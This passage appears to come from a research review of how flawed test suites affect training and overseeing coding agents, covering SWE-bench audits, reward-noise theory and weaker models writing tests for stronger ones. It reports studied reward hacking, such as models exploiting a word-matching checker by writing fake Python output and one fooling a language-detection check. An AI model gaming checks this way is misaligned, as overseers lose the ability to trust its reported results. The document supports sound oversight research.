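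Agents might do badly on the flagged tasks because the tasks are hard. To check this, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged requirements and re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour; 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so for comparison they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. The difference is good evidence that many of the rejected patches were correct, although the 61% surely includes some wrong ones. For example, one loosened Pylint test accepts file paths that the issue gives no reason to accept.

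These results also suggest another explanation for Rajan's 14-point gap. Wrong patches rarely pass a test that requires an arbitrary detail, so tasks with such tests would tend to be among the 35 that resisted attack. Agents also do badly on these overspecified tasks, solving them 57 points less often. If 23% of the 35 were overspecified and none of the 14 were, that alone would produce a gap of about 13 points, even if no wrong patch passed. The real split is probably less extreme, but Rajan's comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

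### What maintainers would merge

A patch can pass every test and still be unfit to merge. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has studied this twice. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches, only four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. One of those four had faulty core functionality, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own.

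For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues. The maintainers weren't told which patches came from a model. METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. After METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the model-written patches that passed the tests.

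Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, which METR thinks better prompting could often fix. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. But the maintainers rejected other patches for breaking unrelated code or not fixing the issue. They found those faults by reading code they could have written themselves, an advantage a weaker overseer would not have.

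The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. This is hard to reconcile with Aggarwal and Hu's results. However, METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, and maintainers may require some of the same conventions that the tests check. With so few cases, the disagreement is only weak evidence against either study.

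### Repairing a loose test suite

When an auditor finds a wrong patch that passes a test suite, the obvious repair is to add a test that the patch fails. Rajan tried this on 11 tasks whose suites had scored poorly in the audit. A language model wrote the new tests, and a model acting as judge read each one to decide whether it would catch the wrong patch. According to the judge, the new tests repaired 10 of the 11 tasks.

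Rajan then ran eight of the 24 tests the judge had approved. Only one passed on the correct solution and failed on the wrong patch. Six failed on the correct solution, and the test runner could not run the last one. The judge had understood what each test was meant to check but missed that the test crashed or expected the wrong result. One test, for a Django function that encodes special characters, expected the function to decode them.

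Rajan therefore changed the procedure so that each new test had to pass on the correct solution before the judge saw it. Of 111 tests, six gave no clear result, and 65 of the other 105 (61.9%) failed on the correct solution. The judge never saw those 65, so the direct evidence that it misses such defects comes from the earlier sample, in which it approved all six faulty tests. Rajan estimates that with the check alone, only three of the 11 tasks would have been repaired. When the model could try again after a failure, nine were repaired.

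Those nine repairs still depend on the judge's opinion that the new tests would catch the wrong patches. A test that accepts one correct solution may also reject other correct ones, as Yu and colleagues found on 53 tasks.

### Auditing without a reference solution

An overseer with no correct solution could still do the first half of Rajan's audit by asking a model for bad patches and checking which ones pass the tests. The overseer must be able to tell that a patch is bad, but this is sometimes easy. A patch that simply deletes the feature is wrong whatever the right fix is, and *RoboBugBench* notes that older repair systems typically passed tests this way.

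A strong reader can also detect overly strict tests without seeing a solution. Without the gold patch, Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 100 of 112 tasks that earlier human reviews had identified as too strict, and only 4 of 94 that reviewers and agents had both found fine. In a separate set of 138 tasks, showing them the gold patch raised the share of strict tasks they caught from 81% to 87%, but it changed no more verdicts than running the same prompt twice. The Qwen Team's judge improved by a similarly modest amount when given the correct patch. However, Aggarwal and Hu's judges were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which could probably have fixed many of these bugs themselves. The tasks were also clear cases, and the judges' accuracy on borderline ones is unknown.

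The lack of a correct solution is most harmful when an overseer writes new tests. Yu and colleagues list their need for a gold patch as a limitation, and Rajan's 65 faulty tests were discovered only because there was a correct program to run them on. An overseer without such a program could still have caught some of the defects. Judging by Rajan's descriptions of the six faulty tests in the first sample, two contained programming mistakes that would have caused an error on any patch, so the overseer could have found them by running the tests once and reading the error message. A third mistook encoding for decoding, which the overseer could have caught by checking what the function already did. Catching the other three required closer knowledge of Django or Astropy, or of the fix itself.

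The overseer could also run each new test on a batch of the agent's attempts and suspect any test that every attempt fails. This would catch all six of the faulty tests if the batch included a correct patch. But on a task that the agent cannot yet solve, every attempt should fail a good test too, so the overseer cannot tell from the results whether the test is faulty.

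## What a flawed test suite does to training

An audit can show that a test suite accepts wrong programs or rejects correct ones, but not how much these errors harm an agent trained on it. Training combines the results of many attempts, so a suite with random errors can still push the agent in the right direction on average. If the same error recurs, the agent may learn to exploit it.

### Why random mistakes mostly cost time

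Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a simple condition for when training works despite mistakes in the tests. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct attempts that the tests accept, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts that they accept. The condition depends on the difference:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

A perfect test suite has a J of 1, and accepting or rejecting code by coin flip has a J of 0. J is negative if the tests accept wrong code more often than correct code.

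For a single task, let $p$ be the probability that the agent's next attempt is wrong. Correct attempts receive an average reward of TPR and wrong ones receive FPR, a gap of $J$. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from both, which leaves the gap unchanged. The full version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$, so a correct attempt's average advantage exceeds a wrong one's by $J/\sigma$.

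Rad and colleagues represent the agent's tendency to answer wrongly as a score $z$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each update lowers $z$ in proportion to the gap in advantage multiplied by $p(1-p)$, because the agent learns most from a mix of correct and wrong attempts. A small change in $z$ then changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With $\eta$ for the learning rate, this gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

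As long as the agent is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, everything here except J is positive. Wrong attempts therefore eventually disappear if J is above 0 and replace correct ones if J is below 0. If J is 0, training doesn't change the share of wrong attempts on average.

The leap-year example has the same pattern. In the group of eight, the original tests accepted all three correct programs and four of the five wrong ones, so J was 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The mistaken test for 1900 rejected every correct program and accepted three of the wrong ones, so J was 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

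Rad and colleagues checked the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks and adding random errors to its rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. They conclude that, as long as J is positive, errors affect how fast the agent learns but not the performance it eventually reaches. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed.

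The theory assumes that the chance of the tests misjudging an attempt depends only on whether the attempt is correct, so every wrong program for a task is equally likely to pass. It also assumes many attempts and small updates, so that training follows its average behavior. The agent has to succeed occasionally from the start, because the rate of change is zero when $p$ is 1. TPR and FPR can change during training, in which case J gives only the current direction of learning. Each task has its own J, so a dataset with a positive average can include tasks where J is zero or negative.

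### A test suite that accepts 30% of wrong code

Suppose a test suite accepts 95% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.65. If the agent writes 1,000 programs and 100 are correct, the tests accept 95 of the correct ones and 270 of the 900 wrong ones. Only 26% of the rewarded programs are correct.

| Agent is right | Rewarded attempts that are correct | Average advantage of a correct attempt | Average advantage of a wrong attempt |
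|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 26% | +0.585 | −0.065 |
| 50% of the time | 76% | +0.325 | −0.325 |
| 90% of the time | 97% | +0.065 | −0.585 |

The table shows advantages before division by $\sigma$. Even when most rewards go to wrong programs, correct attempts score above average and wrong ones slightly below, so the agent improves.

The agent improves slowly, though, and the slowdown is greatest on hard tasks. Solving Rad and colleagues' equation for this test suite gives a training time about four times as long as with perfect tests for going from 1% right to 50% right, and a little over twice as long for going from 50% to 99%.

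Small groups make the problem worse on hard tasks, because they often contain no correct attempt. If the agent is right 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight have none. Perfect tests would reject all eight attempts, and the agent would learn nothing from that group. These flawed tests accept some but not all of the eight in 94% of such groups, so about two in five of all groups train the agent to prefer some wrong programs over others. These effects tend to cancel out if the mistakes are random, because different wrong programs benefit each time, but they add up if the same wrong program passes every time.

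### Mistakes that follow a pattern

A fixed test suite normally gives the same program the same result every time, so its mistakes are not random in the way the theory assumes. In the leap-year example, the original tests reject only the program that crashes. Once training has eliminated that program, every remaining program passes, so J is 0 and learning stops. If the remaining programs keep their relative shares, three in seven attempts are correct however long training continues.

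Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimals. They could compute the right answers, so they could plant mistakes in the checker and still measure accuracy exactly. With a perfect checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Moderate levels of random mistakes delayed this improvement but barely affected the final accuracy.

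In one experiment, the checker also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the reward, which left the model little to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off well below that reached by training with a perfect checker.

The researchers then halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, so that it accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This lowered the false-positive rate at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate, especially the larger one. The researchers suggest that the one-sided checker led the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate. An overseer who chose the checker with the lower false-positive rate before training would therefore have ended up with less accurate models.

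Other checkers accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly correct reasoning, and their accuracy levelled off. When it was "python", they wrote Python-like code, made up its output, and ended up giving almost no correct answers.

This collapse is a problem for the theory even if J can change over time, because the checker accepted every correct answer, so TPR was 1 and J could never fall below 0. The theory treats correct and wrong answers as competitors, but a model learns an approach, and one approach can produce both. Ordinary arithmetic earned the reward about a fifth of the time at first, while an answer containing "python" earned it every time. A coding agent could similarly learn to fix only the exact case in a bug report if the tests for many tasks rewarded that.

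To predict which patterns are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues measured how outputs containing a pattern would score under a perfect checker, compared with the model's other attempts. Rewarding a common pattern tended to cause collapse if the pattern was associated with wrong answers, while accuracy usually levelled off if it was associated with correct ones. Rare patterns associated with wrong answers tended to disappear. This measure is useful, but calculating it requires knowing which answers are correct, and a weaker overseer often doesn't know this.

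Rejecting correct answers did much less harm, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every answer in English. The smaller model learned to answer in Chinese, and the larger one found a way to fool the software that identified the language. Both then improved at arithmetic. An agent can improve this way only if it has some way to get a correct answer accepted. If a test requires a function name that appears nowhere in the issue, an agent that can't guess the name will have even a correct solution rejected.

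Using a perfect checker on every tenth step mostly rescued the models whose accuracy had levelled off, but preventing the "python" collapse took one on every second step. These experiments used planted mistakes on arithmetic problems, so they show what can happen rather than how often real test suites cause such failures.

### Adjusting the rewards

An overseer who knows how often the tests make mistakes could adjust the rewards instead of repairing the tests. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces each reward $r$ with

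$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}.$$

With the test suite that accepts 95% of correct code and 30% of wrong code, an accepted program gets a reward of 1.08 after the adjustment and a rejected one gets −0.46. Correct programs then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0, as they would with perfect tests. But if GRPO then subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation, it cancels the adjustment. Cai and colleagues therefore use the adjusted values directly in the update.

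The forward correction needs only the share of correct programs that the tests reject, here 5%. It gives accepted attempts a weight of 0.05 and rejected attempts a weight of −0.95. The average weight is then 0 for correct attempts and −0.65 for wrong ones, so the agent learns by avoiding wrong attempts.

They tested both corrections on mathematics. When they added random mistakes to the rewards, training with either correction worked nearly as well as training without mistakes. They also tried the forward correction with a real rule-based checker, using a small language model to recheck some rejected answers and estimate how many were right. This raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone across four models. Rewarding the models based on a language model's verdicts worked worse than the rule-based checker for all four, and left one less accurate than before training.

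In a harder test, the checker rejected 45% of correct answers in some formats and 5% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. J was positive for both kinds of format, but uncorrected training still reduced accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. However, the checker accepted wrong answers effectively at random, so there was no pattern like "python" for the model to learn.

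Under either correction, wrong programs that pass still earn the same adjusted reward as correct ones. The overseer also needs to know the error rates, and estimating the false-positive rate would require working out which accepted programs are wrong.

### Training on MBPP's original tests

In his audit of SWE-bench Verified, Rajan suggested directly comparing agents trained on flawed tests with agents trained on repaired ones, at equal cost. Zhang (2026) ran such an experiment with short Python problems in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, and registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

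Zhang trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 problems from MBPP, a benchmark with about three tests per problem. One group of runs used these tests as the reward. The other used the extra tests from MBPP+, an expanded version with about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same. Zhang trained each model five times with each reward, for 400 steps per run, and then scored the results on 292 other problems using the larger sets of tests.

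Training the main model on the original tests produced 8.4 points more reward. The model scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-out problems, and with 95% confidence the true difference was below 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance.

That limit looks loose, because training gained only about 2 points on the held-out problems, and a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The experiment shows that the original tests did little damage in absolute terms, but such a small gain left little for them to damage.

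Zhang's evidence on whether false positives grow is stronger. In the main model, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. The share stayed flat in the second model and fell in the third. Longer runs of 800 steps with two of the models showed no growth either, although for one of them the experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that wrong programs will die out when tests have a positive J. This is consistent with the lack of growth, but only one model showed a decline.

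Training could have made these mistakes more common. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing attempt, every passing attempt was a false positive, so the update favoured only programs that failed the extra tests. But the models made much the same mistakes before training, and training didn't narrow these to a single one. For the most common recurring mistake, all 55 programs that Zhang verified as wrong were different. The results probably differ from those of the arithmetic experiments because each problem's tests had their own gaps, so no single trick worked on every problem as "python" did in those experiments.

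About half of the false positives came from 18 of the 250 problems. Zhang could largely predict which problems would produce false positives before training by taking 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and running both sets of tests on them. On the 77 problems this flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. An overseer could therefore prevent many of the false positives by repairing a few test suites. But finding those suites this way requires a better set of tests to compare against, which a weaker overseer may not have.

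The extra tests have faults too. Zhang went through all 2,821 false positives in the main model and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong (95% confidence interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Many of the others were correct programs that the extra tests wrongly rejected, or programs that failed on inputs the problem didn't allow. The experiment therefore compared two flawed sets of tests, which may have hidden some of the benefit of good ones.

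In a smaller exploratory study, Zhang asked language models to spot the false positives by reading the code without running it. Given a wrong program and a correct one from the small trained models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked the wrong one as more suspect about 89% of the time. For programs it had written itself, this fell to 62% (chance would be 50%). Another large model did about equally badly on the same programs, so the drop probably wasn't mainly due to DeepSeek-V4-Pro judging its own work. The result fits the idea that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to see, though the two sets of programs also differed in other ways.

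### Strengthening tests for real software bugs

Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on bugs in real software as part of Arctic-SWE. They started with 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the old code and passed on the gold patch. An auditor model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote plausible but wrong patches from the issue description and ran them through the scorer used in training. It also wrote correct patches that differed from the gold patch, to catch tests that were too strict.

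The auditor found 5,351 test suites too loose (30.0%) and 3,143 too strict (17.6%). One of the loose suites came from Pillow, an image library that crashed when inverting black-and-white images. The test ran the function but didn't check the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged received the full reward.

The same 27-billion-parameter model then strengthened the loose tests. It could see the gold patch, but its instructions required every new check to follow from the issue or from the software's established behaviour. The gold patch also had to pass the new tests, and the old code had to fail them. In one task, a tool called doccmd had to process whole folders of documents, and a wrong patch passed the loose tests by looking only for two common file types. The new tests included a file type that the user had chosen.

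This produced new tests for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks. For another 281, the model's second review found that the original tests weren't weak, so some of the audit's verdicts were unreliable even with the correct patch available.

Liu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the same 4,889 of these tasks, changing only the tests. On 483 held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified, the copy trained on the strengthened tests scored 59.1% at step 200, while the copy trained on the original tests never scored above 55.5% through step 350. The copy trained on the strengthened tests scored higher at every step where the researchers compared the two.

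This is the most direct evidence that better tests produce a better coding agent, though it appears to rest on one run of each version. Elsewhere in the same work, repeated runs of one training recipe differed by about 2 points, and in a longer run the 4-billion-parameter model lost 8.6 points in the 200 steps after its peak. The 3.6-point gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The new tests had also been shown only to distinguish the gold patch from the old code. Liu and colleagues later began checking that new tests rejected a specific wrong patch, but had done this for only 20 tasks.

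Part of the gap may come from how the training system chose tasks. Once all eight attempts at a task passed, the system never used that task again. By step 250, it had dropped 40.9% of the tasks in the run with the original tests and 29.0% in the run with the strengthened ones. The copy trained on the original tests lost nearly 600 more tasks, some of which it may never have solved properly. Loose tests can remove unsolved tasks from training in this way even if the agent never gets better at exploiting them.

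### Whether the two experiments conflict

Zhang found that false positives didn't grow, and Liu and colleagues found that loose tests made a worse agent. These findings are compatible because a constant supply of false positives can still waste training by rewarding wrong code and making unsolved tasks look finished. Liu and colleagues didn't measure which shortcuts their agent used, so they have no evidence that false positives grew.

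The differences in held-out performance are also more similar as shares of the gain from training than they are in points. Qwen3.5-4B solved about 47% of the SWE-bench Verified problems before training. Training with the strengthened tests raised that by about 12 points, and training with the original tests raised it by about 8, roughly a third less. Zhang's upper limit of 0.75 points is also about a third of the gain from training in that experiment. Zhang's best estimate was much smaller, but the data don't rule out a proportional loss like the one Liu and colleagues saw.

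There are still good reasons to expect a larger effect in Arctic-SWE. Every task in its comparison had tests that the auditor had judged too loose, while Zhang's check flagged fewer than a third of the training problems. Bugs in large projects also allow more partial fixes than short functions do, so a habit of fixing only the reported case could be rewarded on many tasks. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

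Neither experiment used a weaker overseer. MBPP+ relies on reference solutions, and the auditor in Arctic-SWE had the correct patch and was much larger than the model it helped train. Liu and colleagues also excluded 307 tasks that had loose tests. The gold patches for those tasks didn't properly fix the issue, so running them couldn't show whether a new test was right. An overseer with no trusted solution can't check its tests this way on any task.

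## Weaker models writing tests for stronger coders

Language models can write tests for coding tasks that have none, but without special training they do it badly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, gave models a programming problem and a buggy solution and asked for a test that would expose the bug. GPT-4o gave the right output for its chosen input in only 34% of its tests, and 21% of its tests both had the right output and caught the bug. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 27% and 14% on the same measures.

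Researchers have since trained models specifically to write tests, and in a few experiments they used those tests to reward another model. These experiments resemble a weaker model overseeing a stronger one, but in most of them the test writer either wasn't clearly weaker than the coder or had learned from answers that a weaker overseer wouldn't have.

### Rewarding a model for good tests

A test writer's reward has to depend on whether wrong programs fail its tests, as well as on whether correct programs pass them. If a model earned a point for every test that a correct program passes, it could get the full reward by writing tests so easy that wrong programs pass them too.

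*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a method in which one model learns to write both programs and tests. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The system runs every program on these new tests and on trusted tests that came with the task. A program counts as correct if it passes all the trusted tests. If every correct program passes a new test, the test earns one point for each wrong program that fails it. If at least one correct program fails a new test, the test loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

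Take the eight leap-year programs from earlier: three correct ones, three that check only for divisibility by 4, a table of answers that returns "no" for any other year, and one that crashes. CURE would score three possible new tests like this:

| New test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 is a leap year | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | +2 |
| 1900 is not a leap year | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | +4 |
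| 1900 is a leap year | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 | −3 |

These scores depend on the trusted tests separating the correct programs from the wrong ones. If the trusted tests covered only 2020, 2021 and 2000, seven of the eight programs would count as correct. The good test for 1900 would then earn nothing, because the divisible-by-4 programs, now counted as correct, fail it. Another test for 2020 would earn a point for catching the program that crashes. A tester trained on these scores therefore learns to leave out the cases that the trusted tests miss.

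Wang and colleagues derived the reward from a condition for when counting passed tests identifies the correct programs. Let $q$ be the probability that a generated test is right, $a$ the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and $b$ the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. They assume that correct programs pass every right test and fail every wrong one. With enough independent tests, a correct program will almost certainly pass more of them than a wrong program if

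$$\mu = q(1-a) - (1-q)\,b > 0.$$

A correct program passes a test with probability $q$, and a wrong one passes with probability $qa + (1-q)b$. The difference, $\mu$, is Rad and colleagues' J for a single test.

A tester can meet this condition even if most of its tests are wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, wrong programs passed 36.5% of right tests and 9.1% of wrong ones after training. At those rates, $\mu$ is positive as long as more than about one test in eight is right. But this depends on wrong programs usually failing the wrong tests too. If the tester and the coder misread a task in the same way, as separate programmers often do, the wrong programs will pass the wrong tests. If they pass every wrong test, more than 61% of the tests have to be right.

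The reward also has to count how many tests a program passes, rather than require it to pass them all. If 85% of a model's tests are right and its mistakes are independent, only about 7% of its 16-test suites will be entirely correct. An all-or-nothing reward would then reject correct programs on nearly every task.

### Training the tester and the coder against each other

*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) introduces UTRL, a method that trains two separate models, a tester and a coder, which both start as copies of Qwen3-4B. For each task, the coder writes eight programs and the tester writes a suite of tests. UTRL discards any test that a reference solution fails. The tester's main reward is the share of the eight programs that fail at least one of the remaining tests.

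The tester also earns a smaller reward for the share of its tests that the reference solution passes. Without this reward, more than half of its tests were wrong. In the first version, a tester could score 100% by writing a single trivial test. The tester did end up writing only a few trivial tests, so Lee and colleagues made the reward scale with the number of valid tests whenever the suite has fewer than 12.

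The system alternates between training the tester and training the coder, which is rewarded for the share of valid tests it passes. In the first round, the tester learned to catch about 63% of the coder's programs. After the coder was trained, the same tester caught only 37%, and training the tester further raised this to about 45%.

On its own, that drop could mean that the coder had learned to write correct programs, or only programs whose mistakes the tests missed. The coder also solved 14.1% of 945 new competition problems, about as many as a copy trained on human-written tests, which supports the first explanation. But for all 15,249 training tasks, a reference solution was used to remove wrong tests before they could affect the coder. The result is therefore good evidence that a small model can find useful test cases when something else ensures that the expected answers are correct.

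Li and colleagues' method, ATGen, also uses a reference solution to check each test's expected output. Once the tester can catch the bug in a training example, the system samples new programs from GPT-4o-mini until it finds a wrong one that passes the tester's current test, then trains on that program instead. After training, their 7-billion-parameter tester wrote a correct test that exposed the bug 37% of the time, up from 14%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of bugs reached 34%, so the harder bugs added little.

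*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* splits training into two stages because good tests are too rare at first. A 1.5-billion-parameter model whose tests had to expose a bug from the start earned almost no reward for long periods. The first stage rewards any test that agrees with the reference solution. Once about three quarters of the model's tests do, the second stage starts, and a test must also fail one of the model's current incorrect programs to earn the reward.

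This training made a 7-billion-parameter model much better at choosing among its own programs. Before training, using its own tests to pick the best of 16 programs raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 14.4% to 18.7%. After training, the same method raised accuracy from 24.1% to 35.4%. However, the coder trained only on existing tests, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model is trained to pass generated ones.

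### A 4-billion-parameter tester for a 14-billion-parameter coder

Wang and colleagues report the result that looks most like successful weak oversight. They used CURE to train a 4-billion-parameter tester, then used its tests as the only reward for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After 150 steps, the larger model had improved about as much as a copy trained on trusted tests. This held for its programs, its own tests, and its accuracy when using those tests to choose among 16 programs.

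But the smaller model was the better programmer. It started as Qwen3-4B, a newer model that reasons at length before answering, while the 14-billion-parameter model answers without that step. Wang and colleagues' own measurements show how far apart they were:

| Benchmark | Programs correct, 4B tester | Programs correct, 14B coder before training | Tests correct, 4B tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 74.6% | 36.4% | 84.6% |
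| MBPP | 89.5% | 76.3% | 83.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.9% | 33.5% | 86.8% |
| CodeContests | 54.6% | 25.6% | 72.2% |
| CodeForces | 30.9% | 7.3% | 65.8% |

The tester outscored the coder on all five benchmarks and solved more than twice as many problems on four of them, so it does not meet the definition of a weaker overseer. It had also trained on 4,500 competition problems with trusted tests. CURE needs no ground-truth code, as Wang and colleagues say, but it does need ground-truth tests.

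The experiment still shows that a model's imperfect tests can replace trusted ones as a reward, at least for 150 steps. The coder improved even though between 13% and 34% of the tester's tests were wrong, depending on the benchmark. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts this when the mistakes don't follow a pattern the coder can learn.

Wang and colleagues also used the 4-billion-parameter model's tests to choose among programs written by two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Compared with using the coders' own tests, this raised average accuracy by 5.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 1.8 points for GPT-4.1-mini. The tester was a better programmer than both coders, by an average of about 21 points over GPT-4o-mini and 6 points over GPT-4.1-mini. The benefit was smaller for the coder closer to the tester's level, but two coders are too few to establish a trend, and neither case shows what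 happens when the coder is stronger than the tester.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the tester may really have been the weaker model. They used its tests to choose the best of 32 programs by Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, larger models from the same family. The tests raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 10.7% to 17.0%, compared with 24.4% for human-written tests. They raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 8.0% to 14.9%, compared with 21.0% for human-written tests. In each case, the small model's tests produced about half the gain that human-written tests did.

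But size is again a poor guide to which model is weaker. The 4-billion-parameter coder that had trained alongside the tester solved 14.1% of the same problems, more than either of the larger models solved without help. If the tester had gained similar skill from its training, it was not the weaker model. Choosing among 32 finished programs also puts much less pressure on the tests than training does, because the coder has no chance to learn what the tests miss.

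### Finding a bad input and knowing the right answer

Wang and colleagues argue that writing a test can be much easier than solving the problem, because the tester only has to work out the answer for one input. Li and colleagues argue that writing a test takes reasoning comparable to writing the program, because predicting an output requires understanding how inputs map to outputs.

The best evidence for Wang and colleagues' view comes from their 14-billion-parameter model after CURE training. It solved only 12.1% of the CodeForces problems in one attempt, but 82.3% of the tests it wrote for them were correct. Some of those tests were probably easy, but when the model wrote 16 programs and chose the one that passed the most of its 16 tests, its accuracy rose to 25.9%. So a model can write tests that help with problems it usually fails to solve. But here the tests only had to catch the model's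 own mistakes, not those of a stronger coder.

Li and colleagues' results show that predicting the right output is harder than choosing an input that exposes a bug. In one experiment, they gave their tester a separate reward for choosing inputs that expose a bug, even when it predicted the wrong output. The share of inputs that exposed a bug rose from 48% to 63%, but the share of tests with the right output fell from 68% to 45%, since inputs that break programs tend to be unusual cases whose outputs are hard to predict. The share of tests that had the right output and also exposed a bug stayed at about 30%.

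A tester with another source of correct outputs could therefore have used about twice as many of its tests. A weaker overseer gains more from such a source, like a slow program, a published table or an older version of the software, than from practice at inventing tricky inputs.

### Keeping the tester fixed while the coder improves

None of the experiments so far measured the abilities of both the test writer and the coder and then varied the gap between them. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, come closest, though their main question was about written requirements. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test short Python functions written by three Anthropic models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 itself and Opus 4.8. Each coder wrote three drafts for each of eight tasks from a brief description. A hidden set of hand-written tests determined which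 drafts were correct.

Haiku and Sonnet each got 38% of their drafts right and Opus got 54%, so Sonnet was measurably weaker than Opus on these tasks, though not by much. Sonnet's tests, written from the same brief description with instructions to cover invalid inputs and edge cases, caught 11 of Haiku's 15 wrong drafts, 7 of Sonnet's own 15, and 2 of Opus's 11. Opus wrote the fewest wrong drafts, but nine of them passed the tests, compared with four of Haiku's and eight of Sonnet's.

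If better programmers make subtler mistakes, as Haeri and Ghelichi suggest, we would expect this pattern, but the evidence is thin. Even if the tests were equally good at catching Sonnet's mistakes and Opus's, a difference as large as 7 of 15 against 2 of 11 would arise by chance about one time in five. The three drafts of each task also tend to share the same bug, so not all of these cases are independent.

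A bigger problem is that the drop from Haiku to Opus could be an accident of one run. In the study's appendix, Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the test writing through a different service, using the same 30 wrong drafts from Haiku and Sonnet. Sonnet's tests caught all 30, up from 18 in the original run.

The repeat also included five other testers. Each wrote tests once from the brief description alone and once with a list of about five written rules for each function. Haeri and Ghelichi scored the tests on the 30 wrong drafts and on 18 correct ones:

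| Tester | Wrong drafts caught, no rules | Wrong drafts caught, with rules | Correct drafts rejected, no rules | Correct drafts rejected, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 93% | 89% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 100% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 77% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 100% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

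GPT-4o-mini is the oldest model in the table and the most likely example of a weaker overseer. Without the rules, its tests accepted 11% of the correct drafts and 27% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of −0.16. Counting only the bugs caught would hide this problem, because the tests rejected most of the wrong drafts, though they rejected correct ones even more often. With the rules, J rises to 0.26.

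These figures are only a rough guide to training outcomes. All the correct drafts came from three tasks and all the wrong ones from the other five, so the J of −0.16 doesn't describe any single task. Still, the false rejections are a reason not to judge a tester only by how many bugs it finds. The stronger testers without rules differed mainly in how they handled uncertainty. GPT-5.5 caught nearly all the wrong drafts but rejected more than half of the correct ones, while Opus rejected no correct drafts but missed half of the wrong ones.

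### What written requirements change

With the rules, Sonnet's tests caught all 41 wrong drafts by the three coders. Haeri and Ghelichi kept the tester and the number of tests the same, so the rules made the difference. They then varied the instructions to find out which part mattered. When they asked the tester to break the task into separate behaviours and test each one, without giving it the rules, its tests caught only 2 of the 30 wrong drafts by Haiku and Sonnet. The tests caught 27 when the tester got the rules as an ordinary paragraph, and all 30 when it got a list with one test per rule.

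The rules gave the tester information that the coders didn't have, so this result doesn't show that good requirements make up for a weak tester. For example, one task was to restrict a number to a range. The rules required an error if the lower limit was above the upper one, but the description given to the coder didn't mention this, so a coder that silently returned one of the limits wasn't necessarily less skilled than the tester.

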